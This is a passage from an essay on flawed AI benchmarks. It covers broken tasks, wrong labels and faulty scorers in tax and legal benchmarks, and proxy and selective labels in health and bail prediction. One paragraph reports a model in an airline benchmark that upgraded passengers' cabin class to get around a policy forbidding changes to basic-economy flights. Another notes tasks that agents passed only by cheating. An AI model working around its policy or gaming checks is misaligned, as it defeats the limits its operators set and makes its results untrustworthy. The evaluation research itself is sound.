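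OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of those tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and systems' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. These then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the surrounding code in several independent passes, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) were broken. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before consulting the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1 per cent) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to adopt the benchmark.

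Most of the faults were of four kinds. Some tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned, so they rejected working code. Some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer. Other tests checked so little that incomplete work passed, and some descriptions suggested the wrong behaviour.

Systems can pass some of the broken tasks. A system with a pass rate of 80.3 per cent passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks in the benchmark were sound, so the system must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, but the engineers chose them as the most common problem in only 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. In the other cases the system presumably guessed an unstated requirement or had seen the original code in training. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro could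 therefore be too high or too low, and subtracting 30 per cent from the number of tasks would not correct them.

The estimate has weaknesses. It may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI also doesn't report giving the engineers unflagged tasks for comparison, which would have shown how often they call a sound task broken. And OpenAI sells systems that the benchmark ranks, although it did report the weak tests that inflate their scores. Still, the two reviews agree fairly well on the size of the problem, which seems large enough to justify the withdrawal.

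### Tasks that no system solves

A task that every system fails might be very hard or defective, and the score is zero either way. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two using the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials. Agents had never honestly passed 125 of the tasks. The researchers applied checks in a fixed order and gave each task the first outcome that fitted.

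| Outcome | Tasks | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | 14 | The author's own solution fails |
| Infrastructure failure | 8 | At least half the failures came from the computing environment |
| Passable only by cheating | 4 | There is firm evidence of a way around the check |
| Candidate for real difficulty | 78 | The author's solution passed every time someone ran it |
| Unresolved | 21 | The records do not show whether the task is solvable |

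A leaderboard would show 0 per cent for two tasks that agents failed in different ways. On one of the 78 candidate tasks, agents failed all 33 trials, typically after producing a lot of output. On another task, from the infrastructure group, all 18 attempts ended before the agent had done any substantive work.

Even the 78 are only candidates. The records contain a single run of the author's solution for 53 of them and two or more runs for the other 25. One successful run shows that the scorer accepts one route, but not whether it would accept other valid routes or whether the agents failed at the part that was supposed to be hard. Bercovich is also an author of the audit, so the audit is not independent support for the criteria in *Good Benchmarks*.

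Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also studied 555 proposed tasks that never entered the benchmark. Agents passed the ambiguous or underspecified ones 17 per cent of the time on average, and the broken or erratic ones 18 per cent. These rates are low enough that the flawed tasks could be mistaken for difficult ones. The reasons for rejection are approximate, since a language model assigned them in a single reading of the review threads.

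This audit would be hard to apply to institutional decisions because its central check would become trivial. For a benefit claim, the reference solution would be the agency's own decision, which would always pass. Bercovich's stronger test does apply. The task's author should be able to give a complete path from the instructions to the accepted answer, with every step at the level of detail the field expects. For a benefit claim, the path would run from the file and the statute to the award. If the author cannot supply it, the task may be unsolvable even if the decision is recorded accurately.

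### Real files and tidy files

OpenAI traces many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro to the origin of its tasks. Programmers wrote the descriptions and tests for one another, often during long exchanges, and did not intend them as self-contained problems. A project's maintainers know things that the description omits, and may reject code that passes every test. Claim files also omit things that the people who use them know. An official may know that a certain clinic always describes its patients as "improving", and discount the word without writing down why.

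OpenAI's remedy is for experienced developers to write new benchmarks for the purpose. NVIDIA's *Design a customer evaluation* gives the opposite advice to a company that wants to know how a system will serve its customers. It recommends against cleaning up the data, removing noisy inputs or generating synthetic examples, because the test should match real use as closely as possible. The advice differs because the tests are meant to support different conclusions. Testing whether a system can apply a statute requires files from which the answer follows, while predicting how it will handle next month's claims requires files like next month's, including the bad ones.

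A benchmark built to support the first conclusion can mislead a reader who draws the second. Suppose a builder keeps only the 1,000 claims on which officials would always agree, and a system scores 95 per cent on them. The other 1,000 claims have an accuracy ceiling of 62 per cent, so the system could expect to match the agency on at most 78.5 per cent of the full set. Users could not tell this from the benchmark.

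*TRACE* describes a similar conflict. A signal weak enough to make the task interesting may be impossible to recover, while a strong one reduces the task to pattern matching. *TRACE* therefore generates messy cases and keeps only those that pass the solvability check. This works because the simulator inserted each cause and the checker has access to it. A benefits agency has no such answer key for its old claims, because the only answer on record is the original decision, and the basis for that decision is in doubt.

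Builders can sometimes make a real case solvable by adding missing information. Bercovich requires the task environment to contain everything the agent needs, which for a benefit claim could include the office's guidance manual and the doctor's replies to follow-up questions. When there is a dispute over missing context, Bercovich suggests stating the disputed fact in the instructions and checking how the results change. If a sentence about how officials read the clinic's letters turns a very hard claim into a very easy one, the earlier failures came from not knowing a local convention and were poor evidence about legal reasoning. Builders can't fix a case this way if an official refused the claim because of an unrecorded impression from an interview.

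### Cases that call for judgement

Bercovich advises builders to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a method for building tests of AI agents, also requires that a final result be verifiable without subjective human judgement. This is sensible because, when competent graders disagree about whether an answer is right, a low score may reflect the grader, and another grader might produce a different ranking. Ambiguous proposals for Terminal-Bench had low pass rates, which a builder could easily mistake for a sign of difficulty.

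But institutions exist partly to decide cases that the rules and the evidence leave open. The agency needs tribunals because the file and the statute don't settle every claim. If a benchmark builder removes every claim on which experts differ, only routine claims remain, and a high score on those is weak evidence of how well a model would handle the claims that go to a hearing. The removed claims would also disproportionately involve conditions that are hard to document. Claims based on chronic pain, for example, would probably be removed more often than claims based on a broken leg, because a broken leg shows on an X-ray and chronic pain often does not.

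Applied literally, the rule against subjective grading wouldn't exclude these cases, because a program can check without any judgement whether a system's answer matches the recorded "award" or "refuse". The contested claims fail on specification, since two experts who read the same file might write checks that accept opposite answers. A builder who looks only at whether the grading is automatic will include them all, and the exact match will make them look objective.

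A benchmark can still be useful when its labels depend on human judgement. Sim allows performance measures that people apply, and counts the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual comparison of search systems, among the successful benchmarks. In its main task, as Prechelt describes it, human assessors decided which documents were relevant to a query. For one query in 1999, organisers pooled the top 100 results from each of 71 systems. The pool contained 1,736 different documents, and the assessors judged 94 of them relevant. The assessors made mistakes, and the procedure treated every document outside the pool as irrelevant, which penalised systems that searched in unusual ways. Despite these flaws, the task ran from 1992 until 1999, when the organisers dropped it because performance had levelled off.

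Bercovich's rule is sound for showing whether an agent can do a particular job, but it is too strict for a benchmark meant to represent an institution's work. This is a reason to keep the contested claims, but not to score them by exact match with one official's decision, which would reward luck and imitation of that official.

A better design would have several officials decide each contested claim independently. The benchmark would then score the systems' stated probabilities against those decisions and report that score separately from the score on settled claims. Graders could also mark the parts of an answer that have a settled solution, such as whether the system found the right section of the statute or identified a medical report as out of date. STAGE-Claw's own rule permits rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria. A system could do well on such a rubric and still reach a different decision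 from the agency's. If the officials are evenly divided on a claim, that difference should not lower the system's score.

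## Labels that do not follow from the rules and facts supplied

In a policy-based benchmark, a system receives a written policy, a question and the facts of a case, and must give the answer that the policy requires, such as the tax on a household's income or the fee for three suitcases. Anyone with the same texts can work out the answer and compare it with the label. This makes the label easier to check than a benefits agency's decision on a claim, which an outsider can rarely prove wrong because the official may have known things that are not in the file.

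In many of these cases, no authority ever made a decision. The taxpayers in RuleArena, one such benchmark, are randomly generated, and the IRS never assessed them. Since there is no official ruling to rely on, a label is right only if it follows from the rules and facts supplied, and otherwise it is misaligned.

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks of this sort, on subjects including taxes, bankruptcy, basketball trades and office work. They found wrong labels, faulty programs behind correct labels, scorers that misjudge answers, and labels that the supplied text cannot support.

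### What it takes to establish a defect

Xiao and Cai check each suspected fault against a frozen release of the benchmark, because maintainers revise their files and later readers need to find the same text. They name the faulty component, explain how it affects scoring, and give a complete example, called a witness, that anyone can work through. They also use a control or trace the fault to its source to separate the suspected cause from other explanations.

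One example comes from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents. A worker named Lucy has a grievance meeting with her employer, and the question asks who can accompany her "other than a colleague and her trade union representative". The recorded answer still includes a colleague and a trade union representative. As a control, Xiao and Cai use a second record with the same policy and scenario, whose question excludes nobody. All four companions recorded there are correct. The policy therefore supports the full list, and the error is in using that list to answer a question that rules out two of the four.

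Some suspect labels turn out to be correct when examined. Xiao and Cai left unchanged another ConditionalQA label, an unqualified "yes" to whether an applicant can request permission to appeal to a higher tribunal. The question was about requesting permission, not obtaining it, so the deadlines and procedures in the policy did not make the answer wrong.

These findings cannot be used to estimate an overall error rate. Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose files they could inspect, and in ConditionalQA they read only 41 cases closely. They chose 17 of those because something had already drawn attention to them or because they served as controls, so the share of errors among the 41 is not a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark. Language models also did much of the reading, and no domain experts checked it. This matters little for arithmetic that a reader can repeat, but more for the interpretation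 of a legal text.

Measuring how often tasks are faulty requires reviewing all of them or a random sample. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reviewed all 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, where an AI agent serves simulated customers under an airline's policy. They found faults in 25 tasks. The recorded actions conflicted with the policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or grading had errors in eight. After they removed these 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that agents could be expected to pass five times in a row rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

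That rise does not by itself show that the excluded tasks were faulty. The first figure corresponds to about 10.4 tasks out of 50 and the second to 10 out of 25, so the agents had reliably passed almost none of the excluded tasks. Excluding 25 sound but very hard tasks would have had the same effect. The evidence for the faults comes from the manual check of each task.

### A missing zero in the tax answers

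*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) produced its tax labels by turning the instructions on US tax forms into a script and running it on 300 invented taxpayers. The script treats like cases alike, but a missing line produces the same mistake in every case where that line matters.

The script did lack a line. On the main form, the taxpayer subtracts credits from tax and must enter zero if the result is negative. Let $t$ be the tax before credits, $c$ the credits, $o$ other taxes and $p$ the payments already made. The script computed the first amount below, and the form requires the second:

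$$a_{\text{script}} = (t - c) + o - p \qquad\qquad a_{\text{form}} = \max(0,\, t - c) + o - p$$

For one taxpayer, $t$ is \$7,102 and $c$ is \$8,192, so $t - c$ is −\$1,090. Other taxes exceed payments by \$703. The script therefore recorded a refund of \$387. Under the form's instructions the taxpayer owes \$703, so a system that followed them was marked wrong.

Xiao and Cai added the missing step, changed nothing else and reran the script. The correction changed 27 of the 300 labels: three in the easiest group, 11 in the middle group and 13 in the hardest. There is strong evidence that the omission was a mistake, because another part of RuleArena's code, which analyses individual rules, does apply the zero. The other 273 labels may contain different errors. In all 300 cases, the script also assumes a value of zero for an input missing from one of the forms, and the correction does not change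 that assumption.

### Programs whose errors cancel

DeonticBench supplies statutes, case facts, and reference programs that derive the answers. In one tax case, Alice supports her father, Bob, and the statute allows a \$2,000 exemption for the taxpayer and another for each dependent. Alice should therefore get \$4,000. The program also arrives at \$4,000, but it omits Alice's own exemption and grants two for Bob because it finds two separate proofs that he is a dependent.

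Comparing final answers can't expose this fault. Xiao and Cai exposed it by deleting one of the two proofs. The exemption fell to \$2,000 and the tax rose from \$25,055.08 to \$25,675.08, because Alice's own exemption was still missing.

In another case, the program only has to confirm that a couple owes \$7,208, the correct amount. When asked for every amount it can derive, it also gives \$5,820 and \$964, because its clauses for higher tax brackets lack lower income limits.

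Xiao and Cai found discrepancies in 20 of the 618 programs they screened, although the output of all 618 passes the benchmark's scoring rule. The labels remain valid, so scores based on final answers are unaffected. But anyone who trains a system on those 20 programs, or shows one to a taxpayer as an explanation, passes on errors that happened not to matter here and could produce wrong answers in other cases.

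### Scorers that misread or ignore answers

LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, includes 96 test questions from an older tax dataset called SARA, each asking how much tax someone owes. The scorer is meant to accept any amount within about 10 per cent of the label, but it deletes decimal points before it reads the number. When the label is \$259,487, it reads the answer "\$259,487.13" as 25,948,713 and rejects it. It would accept "\$2,594.87", which is 100 times too small.

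The scorer has a second fault. With $p$ for the number it reads and $r$ for the label, it accepts an answer if

$$\left|\frac{p}{r + 0.1} - 1\right| < 0.1$$

The 0.1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. But when the label is zero, $p$ must lie between 0.09 and 0.11 to earn credit, and the scorer reads only whole numbers. So no answer, not even "0", can earn credit on the four questions whose label is zero.

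Other scorers are too lenient. In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, an agent must tell three managers what their equipment requests cost and whether their budgets are sufficient. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the expected totals but reversed all three budget judgements, and the official scorer gave full credit. When they restored the judgements and changed one total by a dollar, the score fell to 0.25. Because they wrote the replies themselves, the test doesn't show how often agents benefit from this flaw. In a WorkArena++ scheduling task, the instructions allow at most one hour between requests, but the scorer allows 24.

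### Labels without support in the visible text

A label is unsupported if the policy, question and case shown to the system do not justify it. A decision is underdetermined if those materials allow more than one outcome. Neither condition implies that the opposite label is right.

LegalBench also includes questions about whether statements follow from a statute. One question is whether Alice, with a taxable income of \$97,407, owes \$24,056 under section 1(b). The label is "yes", which is correct under the full statute, where the tax is \$17,544 plus 31 per cent of income above \$76,400, or \$24,056.17. But the excerpt in the prompt stops just before the table of rates. A system can justify the recorded answer only if it already knows the rates, so a correct answer may reflect memory, and a wrong one is poor evidence that the system cannot apply rules.

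Sometimes even the full source does not settle the correct label. In one ConditionalQA case, an employer announces 25 redundancies without "a full consultation", and the question is whether not holding one is acceptable. The label is an unconditional "yes", although the guidance says that redundancies without consultation will almost certainly be unfair. This guidance is enough to reject the label but not to replace it with "no", because the employer may have consulted partially and the case omits facts about timing on which the legal duty depends.

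### What conflicting labels prove

Auditors can sometimes prove that a set of labels contains an error without interpreting any rule. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, built PolicyGuardBench from records of an AI agent's actions on websites. Each of its 59,997 entries pairs a policy with a list of actions and is labeled "violation" or "no violation". Xiao and Cai searched for entries with exactly the same visible text but different labels.

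In a version of the benchmark that keeps training and test records strictly apart, the test set has 11,545 records. It contains 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, 143 records in all. Suppose group $g$ has $v_g$ records labelled "violation" and $n_g$ labelled "no violation". A system that always gives the same answer to the same text must either disagree with all $v_g$ of the first or with all $n_g$ of the second. The smallest possible number of disagreements is therefore

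$$D_{\min} = \sum_{g} \min(v_g,\, n_g) = 61$$

Each of the 60 conflicting groups forces at least one disagreement, and the total is 61, so exactly one group forces two. No such system can therefore score above 11,484 out of 11,545, or 99.47 per cent. Calculating this accuracy ceiling does not require anyone to decide a case again.

The proof doesn't show which labels are wrong. In one pair, the policy forbids opening account pages in the administration system when risk is high. The record has two actions, a click on "REPORTS" and one listed only as "unknown". One copy is labelled a violation and the other is not. A labeller may have made a mistake, or the cause may be that Wen and colleagues had cleaned the original logs, merged redundant steps and shortened some long records. If the unknown action opened an account page in one log and something else in the other, both labels were correct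 for the original logs, but neither follows from the remaining text. Taking the majority label in each group would make the benchmark consistent, but it might delete correct labels.

The bound of 61 is also probably far below the number of doubtful labels, since it excludes wrong labels on texts that occur only once and mistakes repeated on every copy. A language model assigned most of the labels by imitating human annotators. When people labelled 287 entries afresh, they agreed with the existing labels 89.8 per cent of the time. The same rate of disagreement in the test set would affect nearly 1,200 records. Some of those disagreements would come from ambiguous policies, where neither label is clearly wrong.

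### Rescoring the same answers

Xiao and Cai measure how much a defect matters with fixed-output rescoring. They collect a system's answers once, score them with the original benchmark, correct one component of the benchmark, and score the same answers again. The answers don't change, so any difference in score comes from the correction. They did this with one answer per question from each of three language models (Haiku 5.5, GPT6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B).

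| Model | RuleArena Tax, accepted of 300 | LegalBench SARA, accepted of 96 | ConditionalQA, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 → 224 | 8 → 91 | 58.63% → 58.63% |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 → 261 | 9 → 87 | 52.34% → 47.93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 → 220 | 8 → 88 | 58.02% → 47.23% |

The SARA scores rose by 86, 81 and 83 percentage points. Most of the rise came from keeping the decimal point, and accepting zero where the label is zero added four correct answers per model. No answer went from correct to incorrect. Anyone relying on the original scorer would have concluded that these models can hardly calculate tax. Luna also fell from first place to last, but the corrected scores are within four answers of one another, too close to rank the models from a single run.

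The tax correction could move a score by at most 9 points, because it changes only 27 of 300 labels. It did not change the models' order, but it reduced Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 answers to four. Of the 61 newly accepted answers, 48 explicitly apply the zero rule and 13 only reach a subtotal of zero. Haiku also lost credit for one answer, which had refunded \$2,243 too much through a different calculation and happened to match the mistake in the old label.

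The ConditionalQA scores fell because Xiao and Cai count a question without a valid prediction as zero, while the official scorer leaves it out of the average. All three models attempted all 285 questions, but 24 of Luna's responses and 53 of Gemma's did not yield a usable prediction. Counting these as zero is reasonable for a user who needs an answer to every question, but the missing predictions arose in Xiao and Cai's own interface, so the lower scores are not evidence that the models understand policies less well.

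These results do not show that published rankings are wrong. LegalBench is still in use, and the top three systems in Vals AI's October 2026 *LegalBench* ranking were within 0.26 points of one another. Xiao and Cai do not claim that the fault affected such scores, because a ranking can use LegalBench without using the faulty scorer. If a ranking did use that scorer and weighted LegalBench's 162 tasks equally, a correction of this size would raise every system's score by about half a point but change the gaps between systems by only a few hundredths of a point.

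### Wrong answers supplied as solved steps

Rescoring can't measure the effect of a fault that influenced the systems' answers. OpenExempt, a benchmark on the property that bankrupt debtors may keep, gives systems some intermediate results, including the maximum value that each exemption can protect for each asset. The program that calculates these maximums applies an exemption once, even where both spouses can claim it under the benchmark's own notes. In one record, the supplied maximum for an \$8,200 car is \$4,450, yet the recorded final answer protects the car's full value under the same exemption. Similar conflicts occur in 33 of the 100 records in that part of the benchmark.

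Xiao and Cai turned 69 of the records into a simpler task with a definite answer. They specified that both spouses file jointly, own everything equally and use the federal exemptions, and asked for the smallest total value that creditors could still reach. Each model answered three versions of every case, and the versions differed only in the intermediate amounts.

| Model | Original amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts |
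|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

In one case, the couple owns a \$54,990 car. They can protect \$8,900 of it under the vehicle exemption and \$30,850 under a general one, which leaves \$15,240 unprotected. Haiku answered \$19,690 when it was given the original figure of \$4,450 for the vehicle exemption, but it answered correctly when given the corrected figure or no figure.

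After the correction, 18 of Haiku's answers became correct and none became incorrect, which is unlikely to be due to chance even with one run per version. The changes for Luna and Gemma are too small to interpret. All three models answered every case correctly without the supplied amounts, so Haiku's score of 50 out of 69 is weak evidence of how well it can apply the exemptions. The score reflects how much Haiku relies on a figure in the prompt that conflicts with the rules. That reliance could matter in an office where one official builds on another's calculations, but it is a different construct from the ability to apply the exemptions.

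### Corrections, new tasks and open rules

A defect is easiest to repair when it does not affect the policy, question or facts, as with the missing zero and the deleted decimal point. The right answer already followed from the systems' inputs, so maintainers can correct the label or the scorer and rescore old answers.

Adding the missing tax rates to a LegalBench prompt changes what the systems read, so they have to answer again. Their old answers responded to a harder or even impossible question, and comparing those answers with the new label would be unfair. Adding a fact can also give the answer away. ShARC, a benchmark in which systems may ask for more information, has two identical records about a nursing student who wants to know whether she qualifies for a benefit. One is labeled "No", and the other is labeled with a question about whether she is Native American. The fact behind the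 "No" appears only in a hidden note, and showing it to the system would leave much less to work out. Maintainers could instead exclude such records, but they should then report how many cases remain, since the score will cover a different set of cases.

If a rule allows more than one answer, correcting the label or adding facts about the case will not help. RuleArena's airline rules grant some bags free of charge, with a higher weight limit, but do not specify which bags qualify. For one first-class passenger, the total is \$1,019 under one choice and \$949 under another. The reference program uses the choice with the larger savings, but the task does not state this convention.

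Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, translated the airline rules into formal logic and found two or three permissible answers for 94 of the 300 questions. They added an instruction to the logic program to choose the cheapest. A language model that extracted the facts for this program then reached 100 per cent accuracy, against 38 per cent when it read the policy directly. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the logic program had the extra instruction, but even if the ambiguity explained every failure on those 94 questions, a gap of about 31 points would remain. The instruction is sensible, but it creates a new task, so scores on the original task are not comparable with scores on the new one.

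Maintainers can also hide a gap in the rules by setting the answer for each case separately. In τ²-bench, a later version of the airline tasks, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers change cabin class. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model upgraded passengers and then changed their flights. The scoring rubric gave credit only for refusal. Anthropic has an interest in defending its model, but it found that the behaviour disappeared once the policy ruled out changing these flights by any route. It advises against comparing models on these tasks.

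The next version, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the revisions did not change the policy, and two tasks under the same clause now have opposite answers, one allowing a workaround and the other refusing it. Instructions to the simulated customers settle each task separately. A single clarifying rule would have settled both cases, but the clause is still ambiguous for anyone writing a new task.

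Sometimes a rule deliberately allows more than one answer. In SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures, suspension is the default for medium-risk accounts, but an investigator may issue a warning instead. Its records contain 50 suspensions and 39 warnings at that risk level. Rewriting the rule to require a single answer would remove discretion the institution wanted, so a scorer would do better to accept any response the policy permits.

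*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from ambiguities in Amazon's returns policy. Each case has at least two defensible outcomes, such as a refund, a replacement or a refusal. A language model rates how well the agent's conduct and decision fit the policy and the customer's request, instead of marking them pass or fail. Four models all chose the same outcome in only 4.2 per cent of scenarios. Some of this disagreement is chance, since the same model often changed its decision when run again. The ratings are also uncertain, since human annotators gave the same score on a five-point scale only 23 per cent of the time, although 72 per cent of their scores were within a point of each other. This kind of scoring does not penalise a defensible decision for differing from a recorded one, but the result may depend on the choice of judge.

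## Official records used as proxies, and outcomes never observed

An auditor can correct a wrong tax label by redoing the calculation, but rechecking does not help when a record is accurate and still misleading. Hospital bills, for example, can be accurate records of spending but misleading when used to measure illness. Even a complete court record of missed hearings does not show how the defendants kept in jail would have behaved if released.

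### Better predictions of the wrong thing

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write $Y^*$ for the outcome that a decision-maker cares about and $Y$ for the recorded proxy that a model predicts. If both are on the same scale, the average gap between them for cases with features $x$ is

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y - Y^* \mid X = x]$$

The best possible prediction of the record is $\mathbb{E}[Y^* \mid X = x] + \delta(x)$. If the gap $\delta(x)$ is the same for everyone, this prediction still ranks people correctly. If the gap varies with $x$, a model that predicts the record well has learned the gap along with the construct, and more data of the same kind will only make it reproduce the gap more precisely.

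Suppose a clinic has two places in a programme for its sickest patients. Anna and Ben have poor access to care and cost \$1,000 a year for each chronic illness, while Carla and Dev have good access and cost \$2,500.

| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Actual cost | Cost predicted from illnesses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | \$6,000 | \$10,500 |
| Ben | 5 | \$5,000 | \$8,750 |
| Carla | 4 | \$10,000 | \$7,000 |
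| Dev | 3 | \$7,500 | \$5,250 |

A model that uses only the number of illnesses, and predicts \$1,750 for each, misses the actual cost by \$3,375 on average. It selects Anna and Ben, who are the sickest, for the places. A model that also uses the patients' postcodes, from which it estimates their access to care, predicts every bill exactly and selects Carla and Dev. A benchmark with cost as its label would rank the second model far above the first.

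*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows with real data that extra information can make predictions of the true outcome worse, even though it generally improves predictions of a proxy. Researchers rarely observe the true outcome, so they often have to decide whether to include a feature based on assumptions they cannot verify.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

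Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the systems use commercial software to score patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product, which predicted each patient's future health care costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients to whom the software had given the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, so the score was not an accurate measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the software treated the lower spending as lower need. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help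 from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers took this result to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they built a version that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. It reduced the bias on one measure by 86 per cent according to Chicago Booth, or 84 per cent according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

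The comparison worked because the researchers had a second measure of need, whose errors differed from those in the bills. That measure was imperfect because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, so the true gap in illness may well have been larger than the study found.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the case as a wrong choice of target, and argues that a conventional evaluation of validity would have approved cost as a reliable measure of health care use. That is true if the construct is use. But the programmes were meant to identify need, and the score failed an ordinary test of validity when it was compared with other evidence of need.

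### Arrests in place of crimes

Researchers commonly use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, although an arrest also depends on whether the police notice the offence. Suppose 10 per cent of the people released in each of two districts commit another offence. If the police arrest half of these offenders in the first district and a fifth in the second, the recorded rates are 5 and 2 per cent. A model that uses the district as a feature will predict arrests better than one that doesn't, but it will rate people in the first district as two and a half times as risky when they are equally likely to offend.

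This gap is harder to detect than the one in health care. Obermeyer and colleagues could look for signs of illness in patients whose hospital care had cost little, but police files contain no comparable signs of unreported offences.

### Reference answers in place of facts

A benchmark's answer key can also be a proxy. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", meaning they fluently state false or invented things. To test software that detects hallucinations, researchers often have a language model answer questions that have short reference answers, then automatically label each answer by comparing it with the reference.

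In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out that hallucination labels can follow either of two criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if the reference fails to support any part of it. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a false specific claim. An answer that adds true information missing from the reference is therefore labeled differently under each criterion. If the reference answer to "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" is "William Shakespeare", then "William Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford" is factually correct but not faithful.

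The study used 300 questions, each answered by three small language models. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (0.808 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Seven language models then judged the same answers using differently worded instructions.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference for some judges. The human annotator found 147 of the 300 answers from one model, Mistral-7B, free of hallucination. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of those 147 as hallucinations when its instructions described faithfulness, and 40 when they described factual correctness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 28 and 24 respectively, so a strong model may not apply the criterion the researchers intended. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the added details from answers, the share of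 correct answers wrongly flagged under the faithfulness wording fell from 52.9 to 23.2 per cent, which is good evidence that the additions caused most of these errors.

Faithfulness is often the right thing to measure in a summary, which should add nothing to its source. But when the goal is to measure factual correctness, a detector could raise its score against faithfulness labels just by flagging long answers. The experiments compare labels, not detectors, so they don't show how much published rankings of detectors would change.

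### The defendants nobody released

A proxy exists for every case, but in bail decisions the outcome of interest is missing for everyone the judge detains. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Selective labels are outcomes available only for cases that an institution decided one way. Banks learn about repayment only from the applicants they lend to, and hospitals confirm some diagnoses only in the patients they test.

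Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. They released 73.6 per cent of the defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released failed to appear. If a benchmark labelled every jailed defendant "did not fail to appear", the labels would be true because they had no opportunity to miss court, but a model would earn credit for rating as low-risk the defendants whom judges trusted least.

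Leaving the jailed defendants out avoids that mistake without solving the problem. Suppose a model would release 600 people. Judges released 500 of them, of whom 15 per cent, or 75, failed to appear. Judges detained the other 100. If all 100 would have returned to court, the model's failure rate is 75 out of 600. If none would have, it is 175 out of 600:

$$12.5\% = \frac{75}{600} \;\le\; \text{failure rate} \;\le\; \frac{175}{600} \approx 29.2\%$$

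Anyone who reports the model's failure rate as 15 per cent assumes that the detained defendants were no riskier than the released ones. That would mean the judges had learned nothing useful from the files or the hearings. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow the range, because judges would detain some of those defendants too.

The usual measures of accuracy, when calculated on released defendants, do not show whether a model could improve on judges' decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point about their own model, which ranked released defendants moderately well. Even an excellent model could not help if judges already sorted defendants perfectly, while a weak one could help if judges released people at random.

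### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some comparisons between a model and a judge need only observed outcomes. If the model would jail someone the judge released, court records show what that person did after release. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and that 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear.

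This could still mean that judges knew the risk and chose to accept it. To find out, the researchers used a method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction. They started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, who let 82.9 per cent go. They then simulated jailing those the model rated riskiest, highest risk first, until the release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. Everyone still free in the simulation had a recorded outcome, so the researchers could compare the failure rate under the model with that of the stricter judges.

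The second most lenient fifth of judges released 6.6 percentage points fewer defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9 per cent fewer failures to appear. Jailing the same number of extra defendants in order of the model's predicted risk would have cut failures by 20.1 per cent. Using the same ordering, raising the detention rate by 2.8 percentage points would have matched the judges' 9.9 per cent reduction.

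Contraction requires lenient and strict judges to have similar cases. This seems reasonable in New York, because the judge a defendant faced depended largely on who was working that day, and defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary with the judge's leniency. The method also requires that lenient judges be no better than strict ones at spotting risks that the files don't show, since the model's results would then partly reflect the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. Its predictions also fitted the defendants whom stricter judges had released, which is evidence against such a difference in skill. However, contraction cannot evaluate a model that would release people whom even the lenient judges jailed.

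### Filling in or bounding the missing outcomes

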